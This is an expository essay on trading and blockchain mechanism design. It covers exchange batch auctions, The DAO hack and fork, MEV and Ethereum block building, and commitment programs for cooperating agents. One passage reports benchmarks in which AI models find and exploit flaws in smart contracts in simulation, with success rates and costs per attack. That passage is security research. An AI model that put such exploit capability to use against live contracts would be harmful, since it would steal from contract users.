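Exchanges have rarely tried the idea, and none of these objections explains why. Budish, Lee and Shim (2024), in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*, look for the reason in how exchanges earn their money. The same American stocks trade on many exchanges, and traders can send orders to whichever is cheapest, so competition keeps trading fees low. But a firm that wants to react quickly to events on a particular exchange needs that exchange's own data feed and a place for its computers next to the exchange's, and no competitor can sell it either. Exchanges therefore make their profits by selling what traders need to compete on speed.

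An exchange that switches to batch auctions can no longer charge much for speed, though it may attract investors with narrower spreads and charge them a higher fee. But the new design is only a set of rules, so other exchanges can copy it, and competition then drives the fee back down. In an earlier version of the paper, Budish and colleagues conclude that a better design would benefit society greatly but benefit the exchange that introduces it much less, and that an incumbent introducing it may lose. The exchanges are themselves in something like a prisoner's dilemma, except that investors would gain if one of them defected by switching to batch auctions.

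Two other obstacles discourage exchanges from adopting batch auctions. According to an analysis for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the first exchange to adopt them would bear the cost of getting the SEC's approval, and its rivals could then use the precedent for free. Exchanges also earn fees on the trades that sniping generates. Indriawan and colleagues found that trading volume in Taiwan rose by 5.8% after the switch, even though trading had become more expensive.

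A regulator could solve the pioneer's problem by making every exchange switch on the same day. The Taiwanese results suggest that the net benefit may be small for thinly traded stocks and that it depends on the interval between auctions. Still, exchanges have a regulator with the authority to require this, and competing states do not.

### Keeping the auctioneer honest

Batch auctions also require traders to trust the exchange in a new way, because it calculates the price from orders they can't see. In *Credible Auctions* (2020), Mohammad Akbarpour and Shengwu Li call an auction credible if the auctioneer has no incentive to break its rules in a way that no bidder could detect.

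The second-price auction fails this test. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so bidders can safely bid what the item is worth to them. Suppose the bids are £100 and £60. The auctioneer should charge £60 but can pretend that somebody else bid £99. The winner sees only her own bid and the price, both of which are consistent with an honest auction.

If the winner pays her own bid instead, the auctioneer gains nothing by inventing a rival bid, but bidders must now guess how far below their true value to bid. An open auction with a rising price solves both problems. Bidders stay in until the price reaches their value, and an auctioneer who pushes the price up with fake bids may be left with the item. But this takes many rounds. Akbarpour and Li prove that no revenue-maximising auction of a single item can at once be credible, take place in one sealed round and make honest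 bidding the best strategy.

Their theorem doesn't cover an exchange with many buyers and sellers, but such an exchange has a similar weakness. The exchange or a dishonest employee could insert an order that shifts the price, or show a favoured firm the other orders before the auction clears. On a blockchain, whoever assembles the next batch of transactions has similar opportunities. After each auction, Taiwan's exchange published the volume traded and the unfilled orders at the five best prices on each side. These figures help traders check the result but don't prove that the other orders were genuine.

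Cryptography can get around Akbarpour and Li's result. In a 2020 design by Matheus Ferreira and Matthew Weinberg, each bidder sends the auctioneer a deposit and a hash of its bid combined with a random number. The bidders reveal their bids only after the auctioneer has forwarded all the hashes to everyone. The auctioneer can't invent a £99 bid after learning of the £100 one, because no hash would match it. It could still submit hashes of fake bids at £80, £90, £110 and £120 in advance and reveal only the two below £100, which would raise the price from £60 to £90. But it would forfeit the deposits on the two it kept hidden, and large enough deposits make the trick unprofitable. Ferreira and Weinberg prove that two rounds then suffice for a credible auction with honest bidding, provided that extremely high valuations are rare enough.

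Such a scheme would be awkward for an exchange that clears several times a second, because every auction would need a second round of messages. A trader could also watch prices elsewhere between the two rounds and decline to reveal an order that had become unprofitable. Alice had the same free option in the atomic swap, and the deposits would have to be large enough to cover it too.

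## The DAO: a contract enforced only by its code

CLS and the stock exchanges have operators who can correct errors, suspend trading or change the rules. The designers of public blockchains tried to do without an operator. In 2016 an investment fund called The DAO, which ran entirely on such a blockchain, lost a third of its money to someone who used its code as written. Most of the blockchain's users then rewrote the ledger to get the money back.

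### From vending machines to blockchains

The computer scientist Nick Szabo, who coined the term "smart contract" in the 1990s, described the vending machine as its primitive ancestor. The machine takes a coin and dispenses a drink, so the buyer and seller don't have to trust each other. It is secure as long as breaking it open costs more than the coins inside are worth. Szabo wanted to build contracts into other property too, such as a car whose electronic keys would pass to the bank's control if the borrower stopped paying. He noted that the software should not make this switch while the car was travelling at speed.

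On Ethereum, a programmer publishes a contract's code at a fixed address on the blockchain, where the contract can hold ether. To use the contract, someone broadcasts a transaction that names the contract, the function to run, the inputs and any ether to send. Every computer in the network, or node, then runs the same code. As *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) explains, nodes that start from the same records and process the same transactions in the same order all reach the same result. If the owner of one node refuses to run a contract or alters a balance, the other nodes ignore that copy. A vending machine's owner has a key to the machine, but the programmer can't stop the contract unless its code includes a way to do so.

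### The attack

The DAO, short for "decentralised autonomous organisation", was a venture capital fund without managers. Investors bought tokens with ether and would vote on which projects to finance. Anyone who disagreed with the others could "split" and take their share of the ether into a new fund called a child DAO. Under The DAO's published terms, the code took precedence over any description of it. The DAO raised more than $150 million in May 2016, according to Fortune (2016).

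The flaw was that when an investor split from The DAO, the code sent out the ether before reducing the investor's balance. The recipient could be another contract, programmed to respond to the payment by calling the split function again. The balance had not yet changed, so The DAO would pay again. An investor with 100 ether who collected 30 payments this way would leave with 3,000.

The security company WithSecure (2016) reports that on 12 June one of The DAO's creators, Stephan Tual, acknowledged a bug of this type in a similar system but wrote that The DAO was not at risk. On 17 June an attacker drained 3.6 million ether, then worth about $53 million, within a few hours.

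However, The DAO's rules prevented anyone from withdrawing ether from a new child DAO for about 27 days. On the day of the attack, Ethereum's creator, Vitalik Buterin (2016), proposed in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* that miners, who ran the computers that added new transactions to the ledger, reject any transaction that reduced the balance of The DAO or its children. This would have frozen the money before the attacker could withdraw it, without reversing any transactions. But researchers soon found that attackers could exploit the change to disrupt the network, according to Hacking Distributed's *Posts from June 2016* (2016). The remaining option was to move the money by changing the ledger, which required a "hard fork", a change of rules that splits the blockchain in two unless everyone adopts it.

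### The fork and the chain that refused

Ethereum has no owner who can change its rules by publishing an update. The miners and the nodes that check their work must each install the new rules (*Timeline of all Ethereum forks (2014 to present)*). Writing for the Ethereum Foundation, which supported the platform's development, Wilcke (2016) said in *To fork or not to fork* that neither the foundation nor any other single body could decide whether to fork. The foundation's developers used an online poll, Carbonvote, to choose the default setting in Geth, a widely used program for running a node. The poll weighted votes by the ether each voter held, so large holders had more say. Futurism's *The Ethereum Hard Fork is Done* puts support for the fork at 87%.

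The fork on 20 July moved about 12 million ether to a contract from which investors could reclaim one ether for every 100 tokens. This was far more than the attacker had taken, because it included the rest of the fund, which volunteers had moved out of reach using the same flaw. Buterin (2016) reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that roughly 85% of miners had joined the new chain. According to Osterrieder (2025), the fork remains the only manual edit to balances in Ethereum's history.

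The others kept running the old software. On their chain, which became Ethereum Classic, the attacker kept the ether. An open letter, supposedly from the attacker, defended this outcome crudely. The writer claimed to have studied the code, found a feature that rewarded splitting, and "rightfully claimed" the proceeds. Whoever wrote it, the argument is awkward for investors who had accepted terms that made the code the agreement.

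The supporters of Ethereum Classic had a better argument, which did not require siding with the thief. Their declaration of independence committed them to a blockchain "truly free from censorship, fraud or third party interference". If a majority can take ether from a thief, it can also take ether from someone who is merely unpopular, and people can rely much less on a guarantee against interference once they know it has exceptions.

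Those who favoured the fork mostly defended it as a legitimate collective decision. Wilcke conceded that "no decision is the right one". Christoph Jentzsch, who wrote the original code for The DAO, thought it remarkable that developers, miners, exchanges and researchers had often put aside their own opinions to carry out the fork. Buterin (2016), in *Onward from the Hard Fork*, wrote that the foundation would follow the community's choice but had never objected to others running the old rules. Unlike most majority decisions, the fork did not bind those who disagreed, since nobody had to join the new chain.

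Ethereum Classic's supporters refused to let a majority change the ledger, which left them on a chain with fewer miners. It costs less to gain control of most of the mining power on such a chain, and anyone who does can rewrite its recent transactions in a "51% attack". Osterrieder notes that Ethereum Classic suffered three of these attacks in 2020.

### Written and meant

A network of nodes executes code as written, even when everyone can see that its programmers meant something else. A judge, by contrast, can ask what the parties to a contract intended, or decide what they would have agreed about an event they never considered. Szabo foresaw the borrower on the motorway, but programmers regularly miss less obvious cases. In November 2025 an attacker took more than $120 million from Balancer, a currency trading application, because its code rounded numbers in the wrong direction.

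Programmers can keep a contract repairable by placing it behind a "proxy", an address that forwards requests to code they can replace. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected 541 real attacks from 2020 to 2026, and only 153 of the contracts involved had a proxy. Nobody could alter the other 388, so the flaw stayed in place after the attack. But anyone who can replace the code to fix a flaw can also replace it to take the money, so a proxy makes users trust an operator again, which the blockchain was supposed to make unnecessary.

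### Data from outside

Nodes can check a signature or a balance, but not events outside the blockchain. Suppose a contract pays a farmer $1 million if rainfall in her district falls below 50 millimetres. Somebody has to supply the rainfall figure. If it comes from one weather service, the farmer gains by bribing an employee there with any sum below $1 million. If the contract instead uses the median of nine services, she has to bribe five. At $50,000 per bribe, the cost of breaking the contract is $250,000, however good its code is. That would protect a policy worth $200,000 but not this one.

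Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* that a fully credible commitment can still fail if its inputs do not match reality. They also warn that an intermediary who vouches for private information can take bribes with little risk if no single participant can prove the cheating. Prices can also be manipulated, even when a contract reads them from another market on the same blockchain. Price manipulation accounts for 23% of the attacks that Huang and colleagues collected.

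This limit matters for arms races. Two governments could place deposits in a smart contract that confiscates the deposit of either side that builds forbidden missiles. Someone would still have to report the missiles to the contract, and the governments would argue about the report much as they do now.

### Changing the rules underneath

The DAO's code could not stop Ethereum's users from changing the system that ran it. To break the contract and get the money back, an investor had to persuade most of the network to make such a change. This was unusually easy in 2016. Ethereum was a year old, the attacker could not yet withdraw the ether, and the fund held about one-seventh of all ether, so a large part of the community wanted the same result. The theft from Balancer led to no such change on Ethereum.

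No single party can therefore stop a contract on a large blockchain, but enough participants acting together can. How much protection this gives depends on who runs the nodes. If a handful of states ran a private ledger to enforce a treaty among themselves, a majority of them could agree at a single meeting to rewrite the ledger.

### Binding offers used against the players

So far the contracts have served the people who signed up to them. But anyone can publish a smart contract, including an outsider who wants to profit from other people's dealings. *Game Manipulators* (Ramírez, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2023) shows how this could work. In the table, Row's payoff comes first, and the brackets show how an outsider's offer changes it.

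| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Top** | 4 (6), 14 | 9 (11), 13 |
| **Row plays Bottom** | 5, 6 | 10, 10 |

Without the offer, Bottom is better for Row whatever Column does. Column expects Bottom and plays Right, and both get 10. The outsider now deposits 2 in a smart contract. Row can either pay the outsider 3, or refuse and receive the 2 if he plays Top.

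Refusing leaves Row worse off despite the bonus, because the bonus makes Top better for him whatever Column does. Column foresees this and switches to Left, where she gets 14 instead of 13, and Row gets 6. If he pays the 3, the original game goes ahead and he finishes with 7. So he pays, and the outsider earns 3 without spending anything.

The threat works only because it is binding. If the outsider were free to withdraw the offer, Row could ignore it, because the outsider would have no reason to hand over the 2 once Row had refused. A notary could also hold the deposit, but a smart contract makes the scheme available to anonymous people whom regulators cannot easily reach.

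Row can defend himself with a contract that binds him to refuse the offer and to pay 2 to Column for playing Right. They then play Top and Right, which gives Row 9 and Column 15, while the outsider loses 2. This works only if Row responds in time and Column trusts his offer. Ramírez and colleagues also simulated players who learn by trial and error. These players refused the original offer, so the extortion lost money, but Row's payoff still fell from 10 to 6.

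Bribery can defeat a conditional commitment in the prisoner's dilemma in a similar way. Suppose Row's device cooperates only when Column does. If an outsider makes a binding promise to pay Column 2.5 for defecting, Column's payoff from defecting rises from 1 to 3.5, above the 3 it gets for cooperating. Column then defects, Row's device defects in response, and Row gets 1. A weapons supplier who would earn more than 2.5 from the resulting arms race would profit from offering the bribe.

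### What AI does to the cost of breaking

Finding a flaw in a contract used to take a skilled person's time. In December 2025 Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project with the AI company Anthropic, published SCONE-bench, a test built from 405 contracts that attackers had robbed between 2020 and 2025. In simulation, ten AI models robbed 207 of them. The models might have read about the older thefts during training, so the researchers looked separately at 34 contracts robbed after the training data ended. The three best models robbed 19 of these, for up to $4.6 million. A year earlier, models had succeeded on only 2%.

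The researchers also ran two of the models on 2,849 live contracts with no known flaws, again in simulation. Both found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. Running the cheaper model, GPT-5, on every contract cost $3,476, or $1.22 each, which left an average profit of $109 per flaw. Four days after the models found one of the flaws, a real attacker discovered it independently and took about $1,000.

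Newer models do much better. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview robbed all 12 contracts in an updated test, taking a simulated $35 million. It estimates that the takings of recent Claude models double every 0.7 months. That rate is fragile because a few rich contracts dominate the totals, and two of them made up 92% of the value in the earlier test. The improvement itself is not in doubt, as OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) also reports a rise from 33.3% to 71.0% in about six months on a different set of flaws.

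AI also helps defenders, but so far less than it helps attackers. In tests by Huang and colleagues, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 43.7% at exploiting flaws, 37.5% at detecting them and 23.4% at repairing them. Exploiting them cost an average of $2.39 per case. Repair is harder because the contract must keep working. The agent's repairs stopped the original attack in 48% of cases, but half of those repairs also blocked legitimate transactions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped 99% of the attacks but produced an acceptable repair in only 1% of cases, which suggests that it usually broke the contract.

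Gao, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing*, gave agents reusable auditing guides and raised GPT-5.5's detection score by 22.8%. They also point out that a defender has to fix every flaw, because an attacker needs only one. *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* (2026) proposes making deployed contracts more work for AI to analyse. The code still has to be available to read, because people need to read a contract before they can trust it without trusting its author.

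Contracts that were once too small or obscure for anyone to bother examining can now be worth attacking. In the 2025 experiment, finding a flaw cost about $1,738 on average, including fruitless searches, so a flaw had to yield more than that to be worth looking for. If scanning became ten times cheaper, the threshold would fall to about $174. Both figures are far below the limit of about $10 million that Buterin advised programmers in 2016 to set for most contracts until they had better tools and more experience.

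AI does little to help an attacker break a contract with no flaw, since the attacker must still overpower the network or corrupt its data. But a flawed contract may now cost only a few dollars to break, and users don't know whether theirs has a flaw. Owners can run the same AI models as attackers before they publish the code, when any flaw is still easy to fix. If no one can alter the contract after that, this is their only chance to fix it, and the contract must withstand every model released while it holds money.

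## Ethereum block building: a race contained and a market concentrated

A smart contract runs the same code for everyone, but what a user gets from it often depends on whose transaction arrives first. Ethereum records transactions in blocks, now one every 12 seconds, and whoever assembles a block decides which transactions go in and in what order. Researchers call the profit available from these choices maximal extractable value, or MEV.

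### Front-running a trade

Much of this profit comes from decentralised exchanges, smart contracts that hold a pool of two currencies and trade with anyone. In a common design, the contract sets its price so that the product of the two holdings stays constant. Suppose a pool holds 660 ether and $1 million, and Dana pays in $100,000. The pool now has $1.1 million, so it must keep 600 ether, and Dana receives 60.

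An attacker sees Dana's order in the mempool, the public list of pending transactions, and arranges to trade both before and after her.

| Trade | Pool afterwards |
|---|---|
| Attacker pays $100,000 for 60 ether | $1.1 million and 600 ether |
| Dana pays $100,000 for 50 ether | $1.2 million and 550 ether |
| Attacker sells 60 ether for about $118,000 | $1.08 million and 610 ether |

The attacker makes about $18,000, and Dana gets 50 ether instead of 60. Traders call this a sandwich attack. Dana can tell the contract to cancel her trade if she would receive less than, say, 58 ether, but that only limits how much the attacker can take. Some MEV doesn't harm traders this way. For example, a trader who buys on an exchange where the price is low and sells on one where it is high brings the two prices closer together.

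*SoK*, a history of MEV (Mancino and Sevim, 2026), reports that a trader using the name pmcgoohan described the sandwich attack on Reddit in August 2014, a year before Ethereum's launch. Miners, who then assembled the blocks, usually put the transactions with the highest fees first, so bots chasing the same profit kept raising their fees to get ahead of one another. This resembled the race for speed on stock exchanges, except that the bots competed partly on fees. The losing bots' failed transactions still took up space in blocks, and the bidding raised fees for everyone else. Researchers also warned that a large enough profit could tempt miners to replace recent blocks with new ones that redirected the profit to themselves.

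In 2021 the research organisation Flashbots gave bots a private channel for sending miners their transactions and bids. Within five months, mining pools with over 97% of Ethereum's computing power had adopted it. This took much of the bidding out of public view but didn't protect users like Dana. Mancino and Sevim cite a study of the period to March 2022 which found that 48% of sandwich attacks went through Flashbots. Miners earned more than before and the bots' owners earned less.

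### Separating proposers from builders

In September 2022 Ethereum replaced its miners with validators, who each deposit at least 32 ether. For every block, the protocol picks one validator at random to be the proposer. This created a new danger that a few large staking companies would come to control the network. A large company could afford expert traders, earn more from each block than someone running a single validator at home, and so attract more deposits.

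Flashbots' answer was MEV-Boost, software that lets proposers auction off the work of assembling a block. Its design, proposer-builder separation, works as follows.

1. Searchers, the bots that look for MEV, send bundles of transactions to specialised firms called builders and offer to pay for inclusion.
2. Builders combine the bundles with users' transactions into complete blocks. They send these to a relay, each with a bid for the proposer.
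3. The relay checks the blocks and shows the proposer the highest bid and a short header that doesn't reveal the transactions.
4. The proposer signs the header, and the relay then publishes the whole block.

The proposer commits to the block before seeing its contents, so it can't copy the searchers' trades and keep the profit. The builder and the proposer both have to trust the relay, which could show the transactions to the proposer early or pass on a bid that the builder never pays.

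The auction worked for small validators. The owner of a single validator can now sell a block on the same terms as a company with thousands, without knowing anything about trading. Within two months of the switch, proposers were selling more than 85% of blocks this way and keeping about 90% of the profits, with the rest going to builders. But the income is very uneven. *ePBS, distilled* (mike, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 the average block brought its proposer about 0.03 ether and the best one 568 ether. The highest-paying 0.1% of blocks accounted for a quarter of all payments. A single validator has the same chance as any other of proposing such a block, but its owner may wait many years for one.

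### How a few builders took over

*Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tracked builders' shares from September 2022 to August 2025. *From Competition to Centralization* (Wu, Thiery and colleagues, 2024) and *How Exclusive are Ethereum Transactions?* (Pahari and Canidio, 2025) give figures for other dates.

| Date | Share of blocks | Source |
|---|---|---|
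| Late 2022 | No builder above 20% | Zhang and colleagues |
| October 2023 to March 2024 | Three builders, about 80% | Mancino and Sevim |
| September 2024 | Two builders, 87.7% | Zhang and colleagues |
| April 2025 | Two builders, over 90% of auctions | Wu and colleagues |
| November 2025 | Three builders, over 90% | Pahari and Canidio |

The two leaders in 2024 and early 2025 were Titan and Beaverbuild. By November 2025 Titan alone built about half of all blocks.

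The usual explanation for the market's concentration is exclusive order flow, meaning transactions that only one builder receives. Suppose two builders both see public transactions that pay 1 ether in fees. One also has exclusive transactions worth 0.20 ether, and the other has some worth 0.05. The weaker builder can bid at most 1.05 ether without losing money, so the stronger one wins by bidding slightly more and keeps almost 0.15. The public transactions add nothing to either builder's profit, because both builders include their full value in their bids.

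Winning blocks then attracts more exclusive orders. A builder with half the market wins every second block on average, so a searcher that relies on it waits about 24 seconds. If the builder has 5% of the market, the wait is about four minutes, and by then most trading opportunities are gone. The searcher could send its trade to every builder, but any of them might copy it. Searchers therefore prefer a few large builders that they trust, and their orders help those builders win more blocks.

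Wu and colleagues tested whether speed or access to orders matters more by simulating auctions among ten builders, using data from July to September 2024 to set the values. When all ten had similar speed and access, they bid most of what their private orders were worth, and each won a tenth of the blocks. Giving five builders a lead of up to 200 milliseconds, about the real gap between fast and slow builders, changed the shares only modestly. Giving five builders much better access to private orders let them dominate the market while bidding less, so proposers earned less. This is good evidence that unequal access is enough to concentrate the market. But each auction was simulated independently, so the results don't show whether winning attracts more orders.

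Zhang and colleagues looked for that feedback in 889 million transactions from September 2023 to August 2025. They grouped the transactions by the contract they called, and classed a group as exclusive if the split of its payments among builders differed greatly from the builders' market shares. The 75 exclusive groups supplied 71% of builders' revenue from trading. Until October 2024, the shares of Titan and Beaverbuild rose and fell with their exclusive revenue. After that the link weakened, and the leaders kept their position even when this revenue dropped.

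Small builders with exclusive orders did not catch up. One, "I can haz block?", received nearly all the business of a trading contract that paid out 5,715 ether, yet its market share stayed small. The leaders lost money on many of their blocks, either to defend their market share or because searchers reimbursed them privately. Zhang and colleagues conclude that exclusive orders sped up the concentration but that its root cause is the auction, where a builder that bids only 0.001 ether too little earns nothing. Their correlations are weaker evidence for this conclusion than the researchers suggest, since a builder that wins more blocks for any reason will also collect more exclusive revenue.

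Most researchers see only the winning blocks, so they can't tell whether the losing builders had the same transactions. Pahari and Canidio obtained 15,097 blocks, nearly all of them losers, that builders had sent to one relay during eight minutes on 3 December 2024. Transactions that appeared in only one builder's blocks paid between 77% and 84% of the fees in winning blocks, but only 7% to 8.4% of those fees came from senders who dealt with a single builder. Most came from senders who gave different transactions to different builders.

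This can be reconciled with the 71%, because Zhang and colleagues also counted orders that went to several builders but strongly favoured one. Together, the studies suggest that searchers favour certain builders but few use one exclusively. Beaverbuild sent most of its blocks to other relays, so some transactions in the eight-minute sample may have looked exclusive only because Beaverbuild's copies were missing.

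Ordinary users can be harmed too. Pahari and Canidio found 12 transactions, apparently from users, that first reached only one builder and later appeared in the public mempool. The users had waited longer and still lost their privacy, and one of them suffered a sandwich attack.

### Leaving transactions out

A builder can also refuse to include a transaction. In August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a service that mixes users' coins to hide where they came from. Some builders and relays then began excluding its transactions. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

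Such exclusion delays a transaction but rarely stops it. The sender needs only one willing builder, or one of the roughly 10% of validators who still assemble their own blocks. If the builders who refuse produce a share *c* of all blocks, the average wait is 12/(1 − *c*) seconds, or two minutes when *c* is 90% and 20 minutes when it is 99%. The measured effect was smaller. *Enshrined Proposer Builder Separation in the presence of Maximal Extractable Value* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that censorship lengthened the average wait by 85%.

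By 2025, sanctions were a minor reason for excluding transactions. Data Always and Hasu report in *An MEV Perspective on Glamsterdam* that builders deliberately left out only a few Tornado Cash transactions a day, and that most of these builders were small. Builders more often left out blobs, the bulky packets of data that other networks store on Ethereum, because blobs slow the delivery of bids. This affected about 50,000 transactions a month. One builder, Titan, included blobs in only about 70% of the blocks where some were available. Data Always and Hasu are affiliated with Flashbots, which has competed with Titan as a builder. Still, their figures fit the incentives, since a slow builder loses auctions and leaving out a blob costs it little.

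### Moving the auction into Ethereum

Ethereum's developers want the protocol itself to provide the guarantees that proposers and builders now get from relays. EIP-7732, also called enshrined proposer-builder separation, is the proposal to do this. Week in Ethereum News (2025) reported in August that developers had chosen it as the main consensus change in the Glamsterdam upgrade.

Each builder would deposit at least 1 ether with the protocol. The 12 seconds allotted to a block would then run as follows.

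- At the start, the proposer publishes a short block that contains the winning builder's signed bid but no transactions.
- After three seconds, validators vote on the short block.
- By the sixth second, the builder publishes the transactions, having seen how the vote is going.
- After nine seconds, a committee of 512 validators votes on whether the transactions and any blobs arrived on time.

The protocol can take the bid directly from the builder's deposit. A builder that wins the auction therefore pays even if it never publishes the transactions, provided that the short block received more than 60% of the possible votes.

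The builder can still pay its bid and withhold the block, which gives it a free option like Alice's in the atomic swap. Suppose it has bid 0.1 ether for a block containing a trade that should earn 0.5. Within seconds the price moves, and the trade would now lose 0.3. The builder owes the 0.1 either way, so it does better to withhold the whole block, and everyone else with a transaction in it has to wait.

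Data Always and Hasu expect searchers to bribe builders to cancel bad trades in this way. They also expect builders to share the proceeds with proposers, who would then have little reason to avoid those builders. The option is worth most when prices are volatile, which is also when users most need their transactions to go through. Developers hope to limit the damage by automatically blacklisting builders who withhold blocks. But mike points out that an honest builder may also withhold a block if the short block has attracted too few votes, because publishing would expose the builder's trades in a block that the network might reject.

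The upgrade may not displace the trusted intermediaries either. To pay for the 568-ether block from its deposit, a builder would have to keep at least 568 ether idle. The rules also let builders pay by ordinary transfer, which the proposer cannot check in advance, and mike predicts that both sides will prefer this. He expects proposers to deal with a short list of firms they know, relays to register as builders and keep operating, and small builders to find it harder to enter the market. Commenters on his article replied that builders could also broadcast bids to the whole network, which would be slower but could serve validators who don't connect directly to any builder.

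Data Always and Hasu are more hopeful about competition. Relays now publish the highest bid as the auction runs, which is how the stronger builder in the earlier example knew to stop just above 1.05 ether. The new system could allow sealed bids. The stronger builder would then have to guess what its rival could afford, so it would probably bid more and keep less profit from its exclusive orders. But no rule requires sealed bids, and mike expects auctions to stay open at first because the large firms prefer open auctions.

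The most pessimistic forecast comes from Wang and colleagues, who simulated the new auction using Ethereum data. The Gini coefficient of profits, which is 0 when everyone earns the same and approaches 1 when one party earns everything, rose from 0.17 without the auction to 0.84 with it. In their model, a builder willing to attack users can outbid an honest one. Suppose a block has room for three transactions and the highest fees offered are 30, 20 and 15, for a total of 65. Another user offers a fee of only 5, but a builder could make 50 by attacking that user's trade. A block with the attack (50), its victim (5) and the highest-paying transaction (30) is worth 85, which is 20 more than the honest block.

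However, the simulation compares the new auction with a system in which validators build their own blocks. Ethereum validators have outsourced the building of most blocks since 2022, so much of the predicted rise has presumably happened already. Proposers also received 95.4% of the value of each block in the simulation, which leaves builders less than 5% to divide. The study therefore raises more concern about who would control the order of transactions than about who would profit from it.

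None of these predictions has yet been tested with real money. The Ethereum Foundation's *Protocol Announcements* record that Glamsterdam reached one test network, Sepolia, on 6 October 2026, and that developers postponed its launch on another, Hoodi, later that month. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Sets Dec. 15 Hoodi Test After Glamsterdam Review Finds 200 Issues* (2026) reported on 30 November that the upgrade still had no launch date on the main network.

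### Limiting builders or pooling them

Another proposal, EIP-7805, would limit builders' discretion without trying to increase their number. Selected validators would publish inclusion lists of transactions they had seen waiting in the mempool, and other validators would not vote for a block that left out these transactions when it had room for them. Builders could still choose the order of transactions.

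Data Always and Hasu support the idea but calculate that it would not help 99% of the transactions that builders are known to exclude, because those are mostly blobs. It also would not help traders who avoid the public mempool for fear of sandwich attacks. It would be more useful as insurance against losing the validators who now build their own blocks and include transactions that others refuse, since those validators may disappear as blocks get bigger.

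BuilderNet, launched by Flashbots, Beaverbuild and the software company Nethermind, aims to break the feedback loop between market share and orders. Its members share their orders inside secure hardware that is meant to hide them even from the machine's owner. If the hardware works, searchers can send a trade to all the members without fear of being copied, so they have less reason to favour the largest builder.

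By January 2026 BuilderNet was producing 25.5% of blocks. But Zhang and colleagues found that its orders came from almost the same sources as Beaverbuild's, which suggests that it mostly took over Beaverbuild's share. They add that the special hardware makes entry harder and that members no longer bid against each other. A shared builder can therefore stop its members from stealing trades but still leave proposers with fewer competing bids.

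Sharing also depends on operators not holding transactions back for their own builders. In their eight-minute sample, Pahari and Canidio found 19 transactions that began with one builder and spread to others during the same auction. Most had come through Flashbots' service for protecting users. The researchers infer that Flashbots' builder kept these transactions to itself until it looked likely to lose the auction.

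### A field test for AI agents

Sun and colleagues, several of whom worked at Flashbots or the Ethereum Foundation, argued in 2023 that researchers who want AI agents to cooperate should study this history. Much of that research assumes that agents can bind themselves to an action or hand their choices to a mediator that will carry them out faithfully. Ethereum's users do both whenever they trade, because a transaction is a binding instruction and the block's producer is the mediator that executes it. But the producer can read everyone's instructions, simulate the effect of adding one of its own, and then decide whether to add it. Dana lost 10 ether because she was committed to her trade while the party arranging the trades was still free to choose its own.

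They illustrate the problem with a traffic light. A driver gets 7 for crossing fast while the other waits, 6 for crossing cautiously and 2 for waiting. The light picks one driver at random each time, so each averages about 4.3 per crossing. A driver who bribes the light's operator to let him cross fast every time gains 2.7 per crossing, and the operator could charge him about 2 of that. The other driver can't prove anything from one red light, since a fair light would stop her half the time. Ten in a row would be suspicious, because a fair light would produce that only about one time in a thousand, but agents that meet only once never collect such evidence.

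Agents could demand proof that the mediator followed the rules, or they could watch it and punish cheating. When Sun and colleagues wrote, most working systems relied on punishment because proofs were slow and expensive. They warn that punishment fails when a single breach can be very profitable, and cite an incident on MEV-Boost in April 2023. A validator exploited a flaw in a relay to see a block's transactions early and rearrange them, which cost searchers about $20 million. The validator stood to lose a deposit of 32 ether, then worth less than $60,000.

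Secrecy makes the choice harder, because some methods of cooperation need each agent to know how the others learn or decide, and the agents' owners may not want to reveal this. Revealing it only to a mediator brings back the risk of bribery. Agents that foresee this risk may go back to guessing what the others will do and lose much of the benefit of cooperating.

Ethereum is a strong test bed in one respect. For years it has given anonymous players, whom nobody selected, a reason to spend millions on breaking a mechanism, which laboratory experiments seldom do. Events since 2023 also support the worry about mediators. MEV-Boost largely stopped proposers from taking searchers' trades, but searchers then had to trust builders, and they gave most of their business to a few. Ethereum provides weaker evidence about the agents themselves, because its bots are mostly narrow trading programs that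 compete over the same profits and have little to gain from a lasting agreement with one another.

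## Programs that read each other's code before they play

Dana's trade on Ethereum was a fixed instruction that others could read and exploit. Game theorists have studied something more flexible, a program that reads the other players' programs before it chooses a move.

Conditional promises are hard to define when both sides make them. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, imagine two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements, since each price would have to be $50 below the other. If two players in the prisoner's dilemma each promise to copy the other's move, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit the promises. The solution is to make each promise depend on the text of the other promise, which is fixed, rather than on the resulting move.

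### Cooperating with an exact copy

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) turned this idea into a game in which each player submits a program and a computer runs both programs to determine the players' moves. Each program can read the other, because a program is a file as well as a set of instructions. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs from which neither player can gain by submitting a different one.

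Tennenholtz's example program for the prisoner's dilemma, which later writers call CliqueBot, cooperates if the two players' programs have identical text and defects otherwise. If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 3. If Column submits anything else, Row's CliqueBot defects, so Column gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Column therefore has no reason to switch, even though the players meet only once and no court enforces an agreement between them. This holds however large the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, because Column can no longer defect while Row's CliqueBot cooperates.

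However, if Column's program contains one extra space, the texts differ, so both programs defect and each player gets 1, even though both players wanted to cooperate and wrote the same rule. Two companies that relied on CliqueBot would have to agree on every character in advance, and their cooperation would end if either company fixed a bug on its own.

### Cooperating on proof

In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) study a program that bases its choice on what the other program will do, rather than on how that program is written. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", searches all proofs up to a fixed length for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, DupocBot never cooperates with a program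 that defects against it.

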